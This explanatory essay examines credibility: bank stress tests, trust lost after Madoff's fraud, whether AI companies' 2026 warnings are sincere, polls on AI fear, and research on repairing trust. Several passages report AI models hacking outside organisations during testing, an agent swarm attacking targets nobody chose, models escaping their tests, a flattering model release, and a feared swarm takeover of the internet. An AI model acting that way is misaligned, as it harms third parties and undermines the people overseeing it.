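The European debt crisis was getting worse in 2011, so bank shares would probably have fallen over those six months whatever the test results. But *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* also identifies the 2011 test as the only Europe-wide one with a significant negative market reaction.

### Why did investors believe one and not the other?

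The American test was no stricter than the European ones. It assumed a recession one standard deviation worse than the economic forecast at the time, compared with 1.3 standard deviations in the European test of 2010 and 1.5 in that of 2011. Some critics said the American "stress" scenario was close to what people already expected.

European regulators published about 3,200 data points from their 2011 bank stress test, up from 142 the year before, but investors liked the 2011 test even less. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* concludes that who runs a test and how may matter more to investors than how much data it discloses or how much capital it requires.

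The clearest difference between the US and European stress tests was funding. The US government had said in advance what would happen to a bank that fell short and had promised to fund it if necessary. Europe's governments couldn't agree on a common fund, and in 2010 they left the follow-up to each country. European supervisors therefore had a reason not to find a large shortfall, because finding one might have started a panic they didn't have the means to end.

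The American promise also makes the test's success hard to judge. Investors who expect the government to rescue a bank have less reason to pull their money out, so the promise itself made the banks safer. As with the Y2K repairs, the calm that followed doesn't show whether the original estimates were right.

### How later European tests changed

In October 2011 the European Banking Authority, which had run that year's stress test, announced a review of banks' actual capital and holdings of government debt. It told banks to build extra reserves by June 2012. After it published the results in December, the price of insuring European governments' debt began to fall. The European Central Bank also started a large lending programme for banks that month, so the fall can't be attributed to the review alone.

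Ireland and Spain went further by bringing in outsiders. Ireland's central bank hired BlackRock Solutions, part of an American investment company, to estimate losses on the banks' loans, and published those estimates beside its own. Investors' confidence did not recover strongly until six months later, when the IMF reported that Ireland was using the results to repair its banks.

Spain hired two consulting firms for a first stress test in June 2012, but didn't explain how it would pay for repairing the banks, and investors remained unconvinced. They became calmer in July, when Spain signed an agreement for European funding. One of the firms ran a more detailed test later that year, using the work of auditors and property valuers who had checked the banks' loans.

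Spain's test used scenarios about as severe as the American one, and Ireland's reused the 2011 European scenarios, so neither assumed a harsher recession. But investors no longer had to rely only on the supervisors who had passed the failing banks, and there was money to deal with the results. After the earlier failures, the supervisors' word alone was not enough to convince investors, even when the supervisors were right.

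Stress testing kept some of its value. The American tests continued after the crisis, and although the reaction to them weakened over time, Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors still treated the results as evidence of the banks' resilience.

### The cost to firms that did nothing wrong

Bernard Madoff, an American investment manager, ran an enormous fraud in which he paid existing clients with newer clients' money. It collapsed in December 2008. His firm was registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial regulator. The SEC had received evidence of the fraud as early as 2000 and failed to stop it, so some investors blamed the SEC as well as Madoff.

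Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018), in *Trust Busting*, studied what happened to other investment advisers after Madoff's fraud. They used court records to map the homes of 10,276 victims, then compared 3,951 advisers in areas with more and fewer victims, before and after the fraud came to light. They left out firms alleged to have invested with Madoff, because they wanted to measure lost trust, not the victims' lost wealth.

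Advisers with offices near victims managed about 7 percent less money than they otherwise would have. Advisers whose clients lived in the more affected regions were also over 40 percent more likely to close. Bank deposits rose by about 4 percent in postcodes with more victims. Gurun and colleagues estimate that investors across the country withdrew $363 billion from advisers because of the fraud, about 21 times the $17 billion that a court ordered in restitution. They extrapolated this total from regional differences, and their other estimates range from $318 billion to $430 billion. They found no sign of the money returning within four years.

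The fraud became public during the financial crisis, which hit some regions harder than others. The researchers therefore matched advisers in areas with similar age, wealth and religious makeup, and controlled for changes in each state's economy. The effect remained, and the groups had not differed this way before the fraud became public.

Investors only partly considered how closely an adviser resembled Madoff. They withdrew more from advisers who ran private funds, as Madoff's firm effectively did. But an adviser can steal most easily when the firm holds its clients' money, and the researchers couldn't show that investors withdrew significantly more from those firms. Advisers who also offered financial planning lost far less, perhaps because they knew their clients better. That personal contact may have reassured clients, but it is weak evidence of honesty, since many of Madoff's victims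 had trusted him because he seemed to belong to their community.

The reaction also depended on who people knew. Madoff had targeted Jewish investors and charities, and the withdrawals were concentrated in states with both many victims and large Jewish populations. Members of that community had some reason to be more careful, since another fraudster might target them too. But the fraud was national news, and it showed investors everywhere the same weakness in the SEC's supervision.

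People who left honest advisers and moved their savings into bank deposits missed the recovery in 2009, when American shares returned 28 percent. The advisers they left had no easy way to prove that they were different from Madoff, because his firm had also been registered with the SEC.

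## Should a warning be believed when it comes from the company that profits?

When an AI company warns about its own technology, a sincere warning can sound exactly like one the company gives because it expects to profit. Honest advisers had a similar problem after Madoff's fraud. In 2026, people argued publicly about whether AI companies' warnings were sincere.

### The warnings of 2026

On April 7, Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but gave only selected partners access to it. The company said the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison, a software developer outside the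 company, thought the restriction sounded necessary.

Soon after the announcement, Amodei repeated his concern that AI would cause a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.

The restriction resembled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, but evidence of danger arrived quickly this time. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. These findings support the warning, since attackers could exploit the same flaws if they found them first. They are also strong advertising for a tool that finds flaws, so proof that the model was dangerous can't settle whether Altman was right about the marketing.

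In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Days later, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails in these cases, but the incidents still partly confirmed earlier warnings about losing control of AI.

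On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt".

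*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. A second former Anthropic safety researcher went public with similar fears at about the same time.

Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown a swarm of AI agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

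- Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman supported a slower pace, though he wrote that this didn't mean stopping. Five months earlier he had called Amodei's warnings marketing. He may have changed his mind after his own company's models hacked Hugging Face, or he may recognise marketing more easily in a rival's warnings than in his own. Both companies were preparing to go public, so both had a reason to impress investors.

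Amodei's essay gives a warning with a date, which is rare in this debate. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Goldman's test needs claims of this kind, but "could be capable" is hard to disprove. If nothing happens by then, Amodei can say that the swarm had the ability but nobody released it, or that the slowdown worked. Independent testers could still check whether models had the ability, which would be a fairer test than waiting for a disaster.

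### Does danger sell?

Critics suspect the companies of three motives, the simplest of which is to make their products seem powerful by calling them dangerous. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth so much have to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction. A customer may conclude that AI capable of ending civilisation can also handle ordinary tasks such as office email.

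Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both true and good advertising. He doesn't call Amodei's and Coxon's warnings false, but he thinks they help sell AI whether or not the two men intend it. His argument is therefore harder to refute than an accusation of lying, but people can learn very little from it about the danger. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its products were dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives people no reason to change their beliefs about the danger.

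The argument works better for investors than for ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and the ones he describes show people using it to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If companies thought fear sold products, they would presumably use it in their commercials. An investor deciding whether to pay a very high price for shares has more reason than a customer to care how powerful the technology might become.

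Fear also hurts the industry. Axios reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025. Altman added that the gloomy talk hadn't helped. His two complaints could both be right, even though marketing is supposed to help. A warning might make Anthropic look powerful and responsible while the public fear it causes hurts the whole industry. This is another case of spillover, and it gives one company a reason to warn more than its rivals would like.

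### Do distant risks distract from present harms?

Others suspect that companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from harms that are already happening, since newspaper space that goes to human extinction can't also go to plagiarism or the water that data centres use. Alexander (2026) describes and rejects this suspicion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*.

If the suspicion is right and the warnings distracted people from everyday harms, concern about those harms should have fallen as the warnings multiplied. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its March poll. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). In October,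 eight states sued OpenAI over present harms, which also suggests that the warnings hadn't distracted them.

This isn't conclusive, since concern about everyday harms might have risen if the companies had kept quiet about extinction. Journalists and legislators can also work on fewer issues than the public can worry about, and a poll can't show what they would otherwise have worked on. But the warnings often cover present harms. Amodei's September essay names cyberattacks and economic disruption alongside loss of control, but not plagiarism or water use. A company that wanted to keep regulators away from its current products would do better not to mention that criminals were using them.

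### Would regulation shut out rivals?

According to Alexander, the most popular suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. If AI is dangerous enough, governments may allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because they would make its rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, still thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says. He doesn't give the same credit to Altman or Elon Musk, who also supported the slowdown. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals if they get in its way. That worry is reasonable, since the company weakened its earlier pledge to pause.

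Karpf's main example is the plan for evaluators who work inside the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires it. He mentions advertisements offering about $400,000 a year for entry-level jobs at Anthropic, and argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He also argues that an evaluator paid by people invested in Anthropic isn't independent. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud. The credit rating agencies had much the same conflict of interest.

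These are good objections to the remedy, but they don't count for much against the warning. A plumber who finds a leak and recommends an expensive repair may be overcharging, but the leak is still there. Someone persuaded by Karpf should doubt Anthropic's choice of rules more than its claim that AI needs rules.

It is also hard to infer a company's motive from the rules it proposes. A company that thought its own safety tests worked would want its rivals to adopt them, and so would a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Support for a rule that would hurt Anthropic more than other companies would be better evidence of sincerity. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. A company that campaigned for such liability would be harder to accuse of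 regulatory capture.

### Alexander's replies

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks all three suspicions are "clearly false". He gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

Some warnings about AI come from experts who don't work for the companies. A 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, so a financial stake in AI doesn't always lead people to warn of catastrophe.

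This doesn't quite establish Alexander's claim that outside experts are "just as concerned" as people at the companies, which would need a matching survey of company staff. The academics' warning of a 10 percent chance, with no date, is also much weaker than Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

If independent experts see a serious danger, the companies' sincerity matters much less. Someone who suspects that Anthropic would issue warnings no matter what it found can ignore Anthropic and still have reason to worry. The main complication is that some outside experts used to work at the companies or know people who do. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world", and when experts share friends and arguments, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

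Alexander then argues that company leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long conversation about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he had worried about an arms race between AI organisations and wanted them to cooperate on safety. The slowdown he proposed in 2026 is essentially the same idea.

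That is strong evidence against the theory that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares, but it is less useful for judging other leaders. Amodei hired Page Hedley as an ethics adviser at OpenAI in 2017, and Hedley presented a plan to avoid a "catastrophic" race by forming a coalition of AI companies. According to Hedley's recollection in the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. In November 2026, Brockman and one other person signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. He may have become more worried as AI improved, but his record doesn't show the same long-held fear as Amodei's.

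A long history of fear suggests that a person's warnings are sincere, but it also makes each warning less informative. Alexander describes Amodei at OpenAI as anxious "to the point of paranoia" and constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. If that is accurate, Amodei is sincere but has a high false-alarm rate, so one more warning from him is only weak evidence of danger.

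Amodei's recent call for a slowdown deserves more weight than his 13 years of worry, because it is new. In September, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how to control dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He is reacting to something, perhaps the July incidents.

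Alexander's last reply is that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". Warning of extinction is a risky way to attract customers or obtain a convenient law. Fortune reported that, after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company that wanted light rules to keep out small rivals would have little use for a law that stopped its own work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026), published on October 8, puts the share at 64 percent.

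But companies do foolish things, and a plan that is bad for the industry can still be tempting for one company in it. This reply also doesn't answer Serazio and Karpf, who argue that sincere people can end up giving warnings that suit their business, perhaps without noticing. Neither alleges a plot, so Alexander's evidence that Amodei is sincere is compatible with their argument. Commercial interests may still influence which dangers a company emphasises, when it announces them and which remedies it prefers.

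### Warnings that cost the speaker something

When people can't tell whether a speaker is sincere, a statement is easier to believe if it hurts the speaker's own interests. American courts apply a version of this idea when they make exceptions to their usual exclusion of second-hand statements. They can admit one if the original speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to that speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Sanofi's warning about Dengvaxia was against its interests in the everyday sense, because the company expected to lose money by giving it.

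The dispute about AI warnings is largely about whether they go against the companies' interests. If danger attracts investors or keeps out rivals, a warning does the company no harm and may benefit it. A company that usually has reason to play down danger deserves more belief when it warns, like the reluctant source in the earlier table, but a company that profits from warnings isn't reluctant. Admissions of particular faults are more convincing than general warnings about the future. For example, Anthropic's report that its own models had hacked three organisations gave customers a reason to leave and regulators a reason to investigate, even if it also showed that the models were good at hacking.

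A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere source would avoid because they would lose too much by it. Coxon's resignation is a good example. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Alexander thinks those shares were probably worth millions of dollars. Someone who wanted to promote Anthropic for money would have stayed until the shares vested.

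An invented example shows how much this should matter. Suppose that one danger in ten is real, as in the earlier calculations, and that a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be the trusted source from the table, with error rates of 10 percent, or someone who would warn whether or not the danger is real. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10 percent to only 16 percent. If the speaker gives up a fortune to make the warning, and sincere people are 20 times as likely to do this as insincere ones, the estimate should rise to 41 percent.

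In this example, a warning from a speaker who was certainly sincere would justify 50 percent belief, so no sacrifice by the speaker should raise belief above that. Sacrifice is evidence that people believe what they say, but sincere people can still be wrong, as were the many people in history who gave up everything for a false prophecy.

Coxon's sacrifice is also less simple than it appears, because he still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If his warning damages the whole industry, he may lose money on those shares too, which would make the warning more convincing, but if Serazio is right that fear makes AI companies look powerful, the shares could become more valuable. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's value, which is true, but he could still gain from a rise in OpenAI's. He may also benefit from the more than 115 million views his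 resignation post received, though few people would expect such a post to get that many.

Coxon told Mills that pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners, but that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He didn't accuse it of hiding a disaster either. His resignation is therefore good evidence that an informed person is frightened of the future, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic has already done something wrong.

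Other departures are more or less convincing depending on how much the person gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Mills notes that researchers who resigned over safety from other companies, particularly Google, had usually worked there for years and had presumably already received their shares. They may be just as sincere, but their resignations are weaker evidence of it because they gave up less money. Hubinger gave up no shares by agreeing with Coxon, but he said publicly that his own employer had no plan, which most employees would hesitate to do.

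If a thousand researchers know what Coxon knows and only he resigns, the silence of the other 999 is only weak evidence against him. They may disagree with him, but staying is also comfortable and well paid, and some stay because they think they can make the technology safer from inside.

### Why keep building it?

By the same reasoning, a company weakens its own warning when it keeps building what it warns about. Karpf writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public" and that his concern clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions.

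A company may be right about the dangers of a product it profits from, and it can have reasons to build something it fears. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also thinks a careful company at the front of the field can start a "race to the top". For instance, when researchers choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. On this view, a company that left the race would lose its influence over the others.

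A cynical company would also keep building AI, and could give the same explanation Anthropic gives for doing so. Continued building therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic is sincere, so people have only its word to go on. A warning is better evidence when the company also makes a sacrifice.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its principles. To judge how much it gave up, an outsider would need to know the sums and what the company got in return. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April probably cost it sales. The waiting periods Anthropic announced in November could also give a rival six weeks to catch up, but that disadvantage is small compared with the danger Amodei describes.

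The coordinated slowdown would require companies to give up even less. In September, Amodei wrote that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes companies more likely to accept the policy, but it also makes their support weaker evidence that they believe the warning. A company that is ahead could be happy for everyone to slow down together even if it didn't believe the warning at all.

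Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell when that condition is met, because it depends on what the company believes. A promise to stop at a specified test result would be more credible, though companies have weakened promises of that kind before.

In his November essay, Amodei warns that AI may be very dangerous if companies build it carelessly, but he also reassures readers that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small". The warning is mostly about the industry, while the reassurance is mostly about how Anthropic hopes to behave. Anthropic's profits depend much more directly on the reassurance, because a company that couldn't build AI safely would have no excuse for building it. A sceptic who dismisses the warning as self-serving therefore has more reason to dismiss the reassurance.

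### What did Americans believe?

In September, soon after the warnings, Public First and Quinnipiac each polled American adults nationally about extinction and the industry's leaders, but worded their questions differently. Public First, a London company, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, starting the day after Amodei's essay appeared. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

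| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity | About half: they genuinely believe it; 26%: it is marketing |
| Politico | Whether to pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
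| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Quinnipiac | What American AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the systems' safety, 47% slow down |

The first three answers in Politico's poll add up to 63 percent, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. "Terrified" is too strong, because someone who chose "moderate" may have meant anything from a few percent to an even chance, and people can think a risk is real without being terrified of it.

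Quinnipiac asked about concern, so its 73 percent doesn't mean that fear grew by ten points in two weeks. A person can be very concerned about a small chance of extinction, just as people insure their houses against unlikely fires. The available answers also affect the results. Nearly half of Politico's respondents wanted a pause when the main alternative was to continue, but only 30 percent of Quinnipiac's wanted to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

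The suspicion that these warnings are marketing is more common among commentators than among the public. Only 26 percent of Politico's respondents accepted it, and about twice as many thought the leaders meant what they said. But Quinnipiac found, in a different sample, that 74 percent had little or no trust in such leaders. The two results are compatible, since someone can believe that Amodei is afraid of AI and still not trust him to control it.

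Many people worry about the dangers of AI and also distrust the company leaders who warn of them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74 percent had little or no trust in AI company leaders. Because those figures add up to 147 percent, at least 47 percent of respondents must have been in both groups, and the overlap could be as high as 73 percent.

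Distrust of the leaders might cause some of the worry. Someone who thinks AI companies are greedy and careless has good reason to expect an accident. Worry could equally cause distrust, since a person who believes AI could kill everyone may not think well of the people building it. Or both could come from something else, such as the news in July that AI models had hacked other companies.

The warnings probably don't explain all of the fear, because much of it predates them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were already concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The share has since risen to 61 percent among liberals but is 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups could hear the same warnings, so politics must have affected how people responded to them. President Trump dismisses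 fears that AI threatens humanity, while Sanders repeats them.

The Politico and Quinnipiac polls can't show whether Coxon and Amodei frightened anyone who wasn't already frightened, or whether the industry's past failures are the reason so few people trust it. Each poll questioned a different group of people, once, in the weeks after the warnings. Asking one group the same questions in August and again in late September could have shown who became more worried and whether those people had trusted the companies beforehand.

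## What repairs credibility after a failure?

Most Americans in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A company in that position can try to change what people think of it or become more reliable, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, an apology can restore trust without making the company any safer, and people may not believe a company that has fixed its testing.

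### Apologise or deny?

Most experiments on repairing trust have tested verbal responses. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed interview with a woman applying to be a senior tax accountant. The recruiter told her that people at her previous firm said she had filed a tax return that understated a client's income.

Some students heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), and others that she had broken them deliberately (an integrity violation). She then either took responsibility, apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The recruiter had only hearsay, so the students couldn't tell whether the applicant was guilty.

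Kim and colleagues found that an apology generally worked better than a denial when a job candidate was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Their coefficient for this pattern, which would be 0 if the better response didn't depend on the accusation, was 0.44 for how honest students thought she was, 0.20 for whether they would hire her and 0.14 for how much responsibility they would give her. The square of the coefficient is roughly the share of the differences between students that the pattern explains, which is 19 percent for honesty but only 4 percent for hiring. The study didn't detect the pattern in how competent she seemed or in students' general willingness to take a risk on her.

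Kim and colleagues' explanation is that people draw different conclusions from a single mistake than from a single dishonest act. A good accountant can make a mistake, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology suggests that she will be more careful. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so one admitted fraud seems to prove that she is dishonest. This is similar to Bovens and Hartmann's model of reliability, in which a single proven failure discredits a source.

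This gives a company a reason to describe its failures as incompetence. The applicant's tax return contained the same error in both versions, and only the explanation differed. OpenAI could have blamed the flattering GPT-4o update entirely on a missing test, but it also admitted overriding its testers. Cruise left the dragging out of its accident report, which is harder to explain as incompetence.

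### Why not deny everything?

A second study, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Students generally trusted her more if she had apologised and was found guilty, or had denied it and was found innocent. But if she had cheated deliberately, a false denial barely lowered her ratings on most of the measures, including how honest she seemed. Kim and colleagues call this result irrational.

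The study shows what persuades people, not what should persuade them, so it shouldn't be read as advice to lie. Suppose half of the companies that face an accusation are guilty, and that all the innocent ones and eight in ten of the guilty ones deny it. A denial should then lower the estimated chance of guilt only from 50 to 44 percent, because most guilty companies also deny the accusation.

The students also judged the applicant only once, whereas a company keeps making claims after its denial. People who discover that it lied about one failure have good reason to doubt its next reassurance. A false denial can turn an honest mistake into an integrity violation, and a company that lies to a regulator may also have to pay a fine, as Cruise did.

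Kim and colleagues suggest that managers encourage honesty by placing more trust in people who admit guilt or less in people who lie. The public could do the same with companies. If an admission and a false denial hurt a company equally, it has little reason to admit anything it might be able to hide.

Neither response fully restored trust. Judging by a separate pilot study, students trusted the applicant more after she responded than they would have right after the accusation, but generally less than before it.

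### Does it help to say nothing?

Companies often refuse to comment on an accusation, sometimes for good reasons, such as a duty of confidentiality or an unfinished investigation. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) predicted that this response would combine the weaknesses of apology and denial, because a person who won't comment neither denies guilt nor offers to do better.

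They first tested this with 102 graduate business students and the same kind of job interview. In a second experiment, 241 students in Singapore read about a fictional chief executive who had asked employees to take a pay cut and promised to give up a payout of shares himself. He received the shares anyway, because his contract didn't allow the company to withhold them. Some students read that he had known this when he made the promise, and others read that he hadn't.

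| Accusation | Integrity rating after an apology | After a denial | After a refusal to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant didn't know the rules | 4.98 | 4.21 | 4.17 |
| Accountant cheated deliberately | 2.22 | 4.41 | 3.57 |
| Chief executive didn't know about the contract | 4.70 | 3.99 | 3.60 |
| Chief executive knew about the contract | 2.27 | 2.81 | 2.49 |

In Ferrin and colleagues' first experiment, an apology worked better after an accusation of ignorance than either a denial or a refusal to comment, and refusing to comment worked no better than a denial. When the accusation was dishonesty, refusing to comment fell between an apology and a denial, so it was not quite as bad as the researchers had predicted. They describe the support for their predictions as mixed, and each group had no more than 18 students.

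The chief executive's case is more like that of an AI company that breaks a pledge. Students' beliefs about the cause mattered more than what he said. His least effective response still left him with a rating of 3.60 among students who thought he hadn't known about the contract, while his most effective response left him with only 2.81 among those who thought he had. If people suspect that a company never meant to keep its promise, a well-chosen statement probably can't repair the damage.

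### What if it happens again?

AI companies have each had more than one failure, so evidence from a single accusation is a limited guide. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that failed repeatedly. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the four fully repaired trust in the robot's integrity or restored trust to its starting level. It adds that the robot may have failed again before people had time to recover from the previous failure.

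Webb and colleagues had 38 people each play a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot refused to come and help. It told half the players only that it was busy, and truthfully told the rest that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game.

| What the robot told players | Trust just before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
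|---|---|---|---|
| That it was busy | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Why it couldn't come | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to prevent the initial drop in trust but seems to have helped it recover. The robot came back and behaved well for the rest of the game, so the players had evidence that supported its explanation. On a longer questionnaire, however, average trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it. The benefit may therefore be smaller than it appeared from the ratings during the game.

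Promises are riskier than explanations. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than a robot that had said nothing. This is reasonable, since the second failure was also a broken promise. If OpenAI releases another flattering model, it should likewise lose more trust than if it hadn't promised to block launches over such behaviour.

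In Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Their opinion of it fell less if it repeated the same fault than if it had three different ones. They also rated it higher if it acknowledged that something had gone wrong, even when it couldn't identify the fault.

Someone working with a robot can get used to a single fault and work around it, but the public has no such workaround when a company's models keep escaping from their tests. If the company has already claimed to have fixed the problem, a repeat suggests that it didn't understand the cause or didn't try hard enough. Repeating one failure may therefore be worse for an AI company than it was for the robot.

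The conditions in these experiments were very different from those a real public agency faces. The participants judged a person or robot they had only just met, and they had little to lose. A worker whom MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud could lose a home, and had no other state agency to go to for unemployment benefits. People also hear about an agency from journalists, lawyers and politicians, who may contradict its apology, as happened with Sanofi's reassurances in the Philippines. The experiments give reason to expect that the type of failure affects which response works, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a government or a company.

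### From words to reforms

Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argue that one well-chosen response is rarely enough for an organisation, because its failures usually have several causes. They recommend four steps:

1. Acknowledge the failure quickly, express regret, announce an investigation and stop anything that is still dangerous.
2. Find out what went wrong throughout the organisation and publish the findings.
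3. Apologise and compensate people if the organisation was at fault, then change the rules, incentives or managers that contributed.
4. Check whether the changes worked, and fix whatever didn't.

The second step, diagnosis, is easy to do badly. Early accounts of a fire at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 blamed individual employees, but the official investigation also found poor maintenance, a lack of training and failures by managers. Disciplining a few workers would have left most of those causes in place. Gillespie and Dietz accept that a frank diagnosis may damage trust further at first, but they think hiding it is likely to be worse.

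This is a theory, presented without new data, about employees' trust in their employer. Employees often know enough to notice when management's explanation is false, but the public usually doesn't. The public therefore has more need for independent checks of the diagnosis and the reforms.

Gillespie and Dietz also distinguish between reforms that show good qualities and reforms that prevent bad behaviour. An organisation can recover from a failure of competence by doing good work, but good behaviour is less convincing after a failure of honesty. As Sobel's theory of credibility implies, a dishonest organisation can also behave well for a time, so the organisation needs rules and monitoring that make dishonesty difficult. For example, if Florida proves that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, a series of well-tested products wouldn't address the problem, but protecting employees who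 report such warnings to the authorities might.

They think such controls restore more trust if the organisation adopts them voluntarily, since people may suspect that a company forced to obey a rule will look for ways around it. But a company can weaken or drop a voluntary control, as four AI companies did with their pledges to pause. Legal duties give people more reason to expect the behaviour to continue, though they reveal less about a company's character because honest and dishonest companies both have to obey them.

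### What will the new state laws change?

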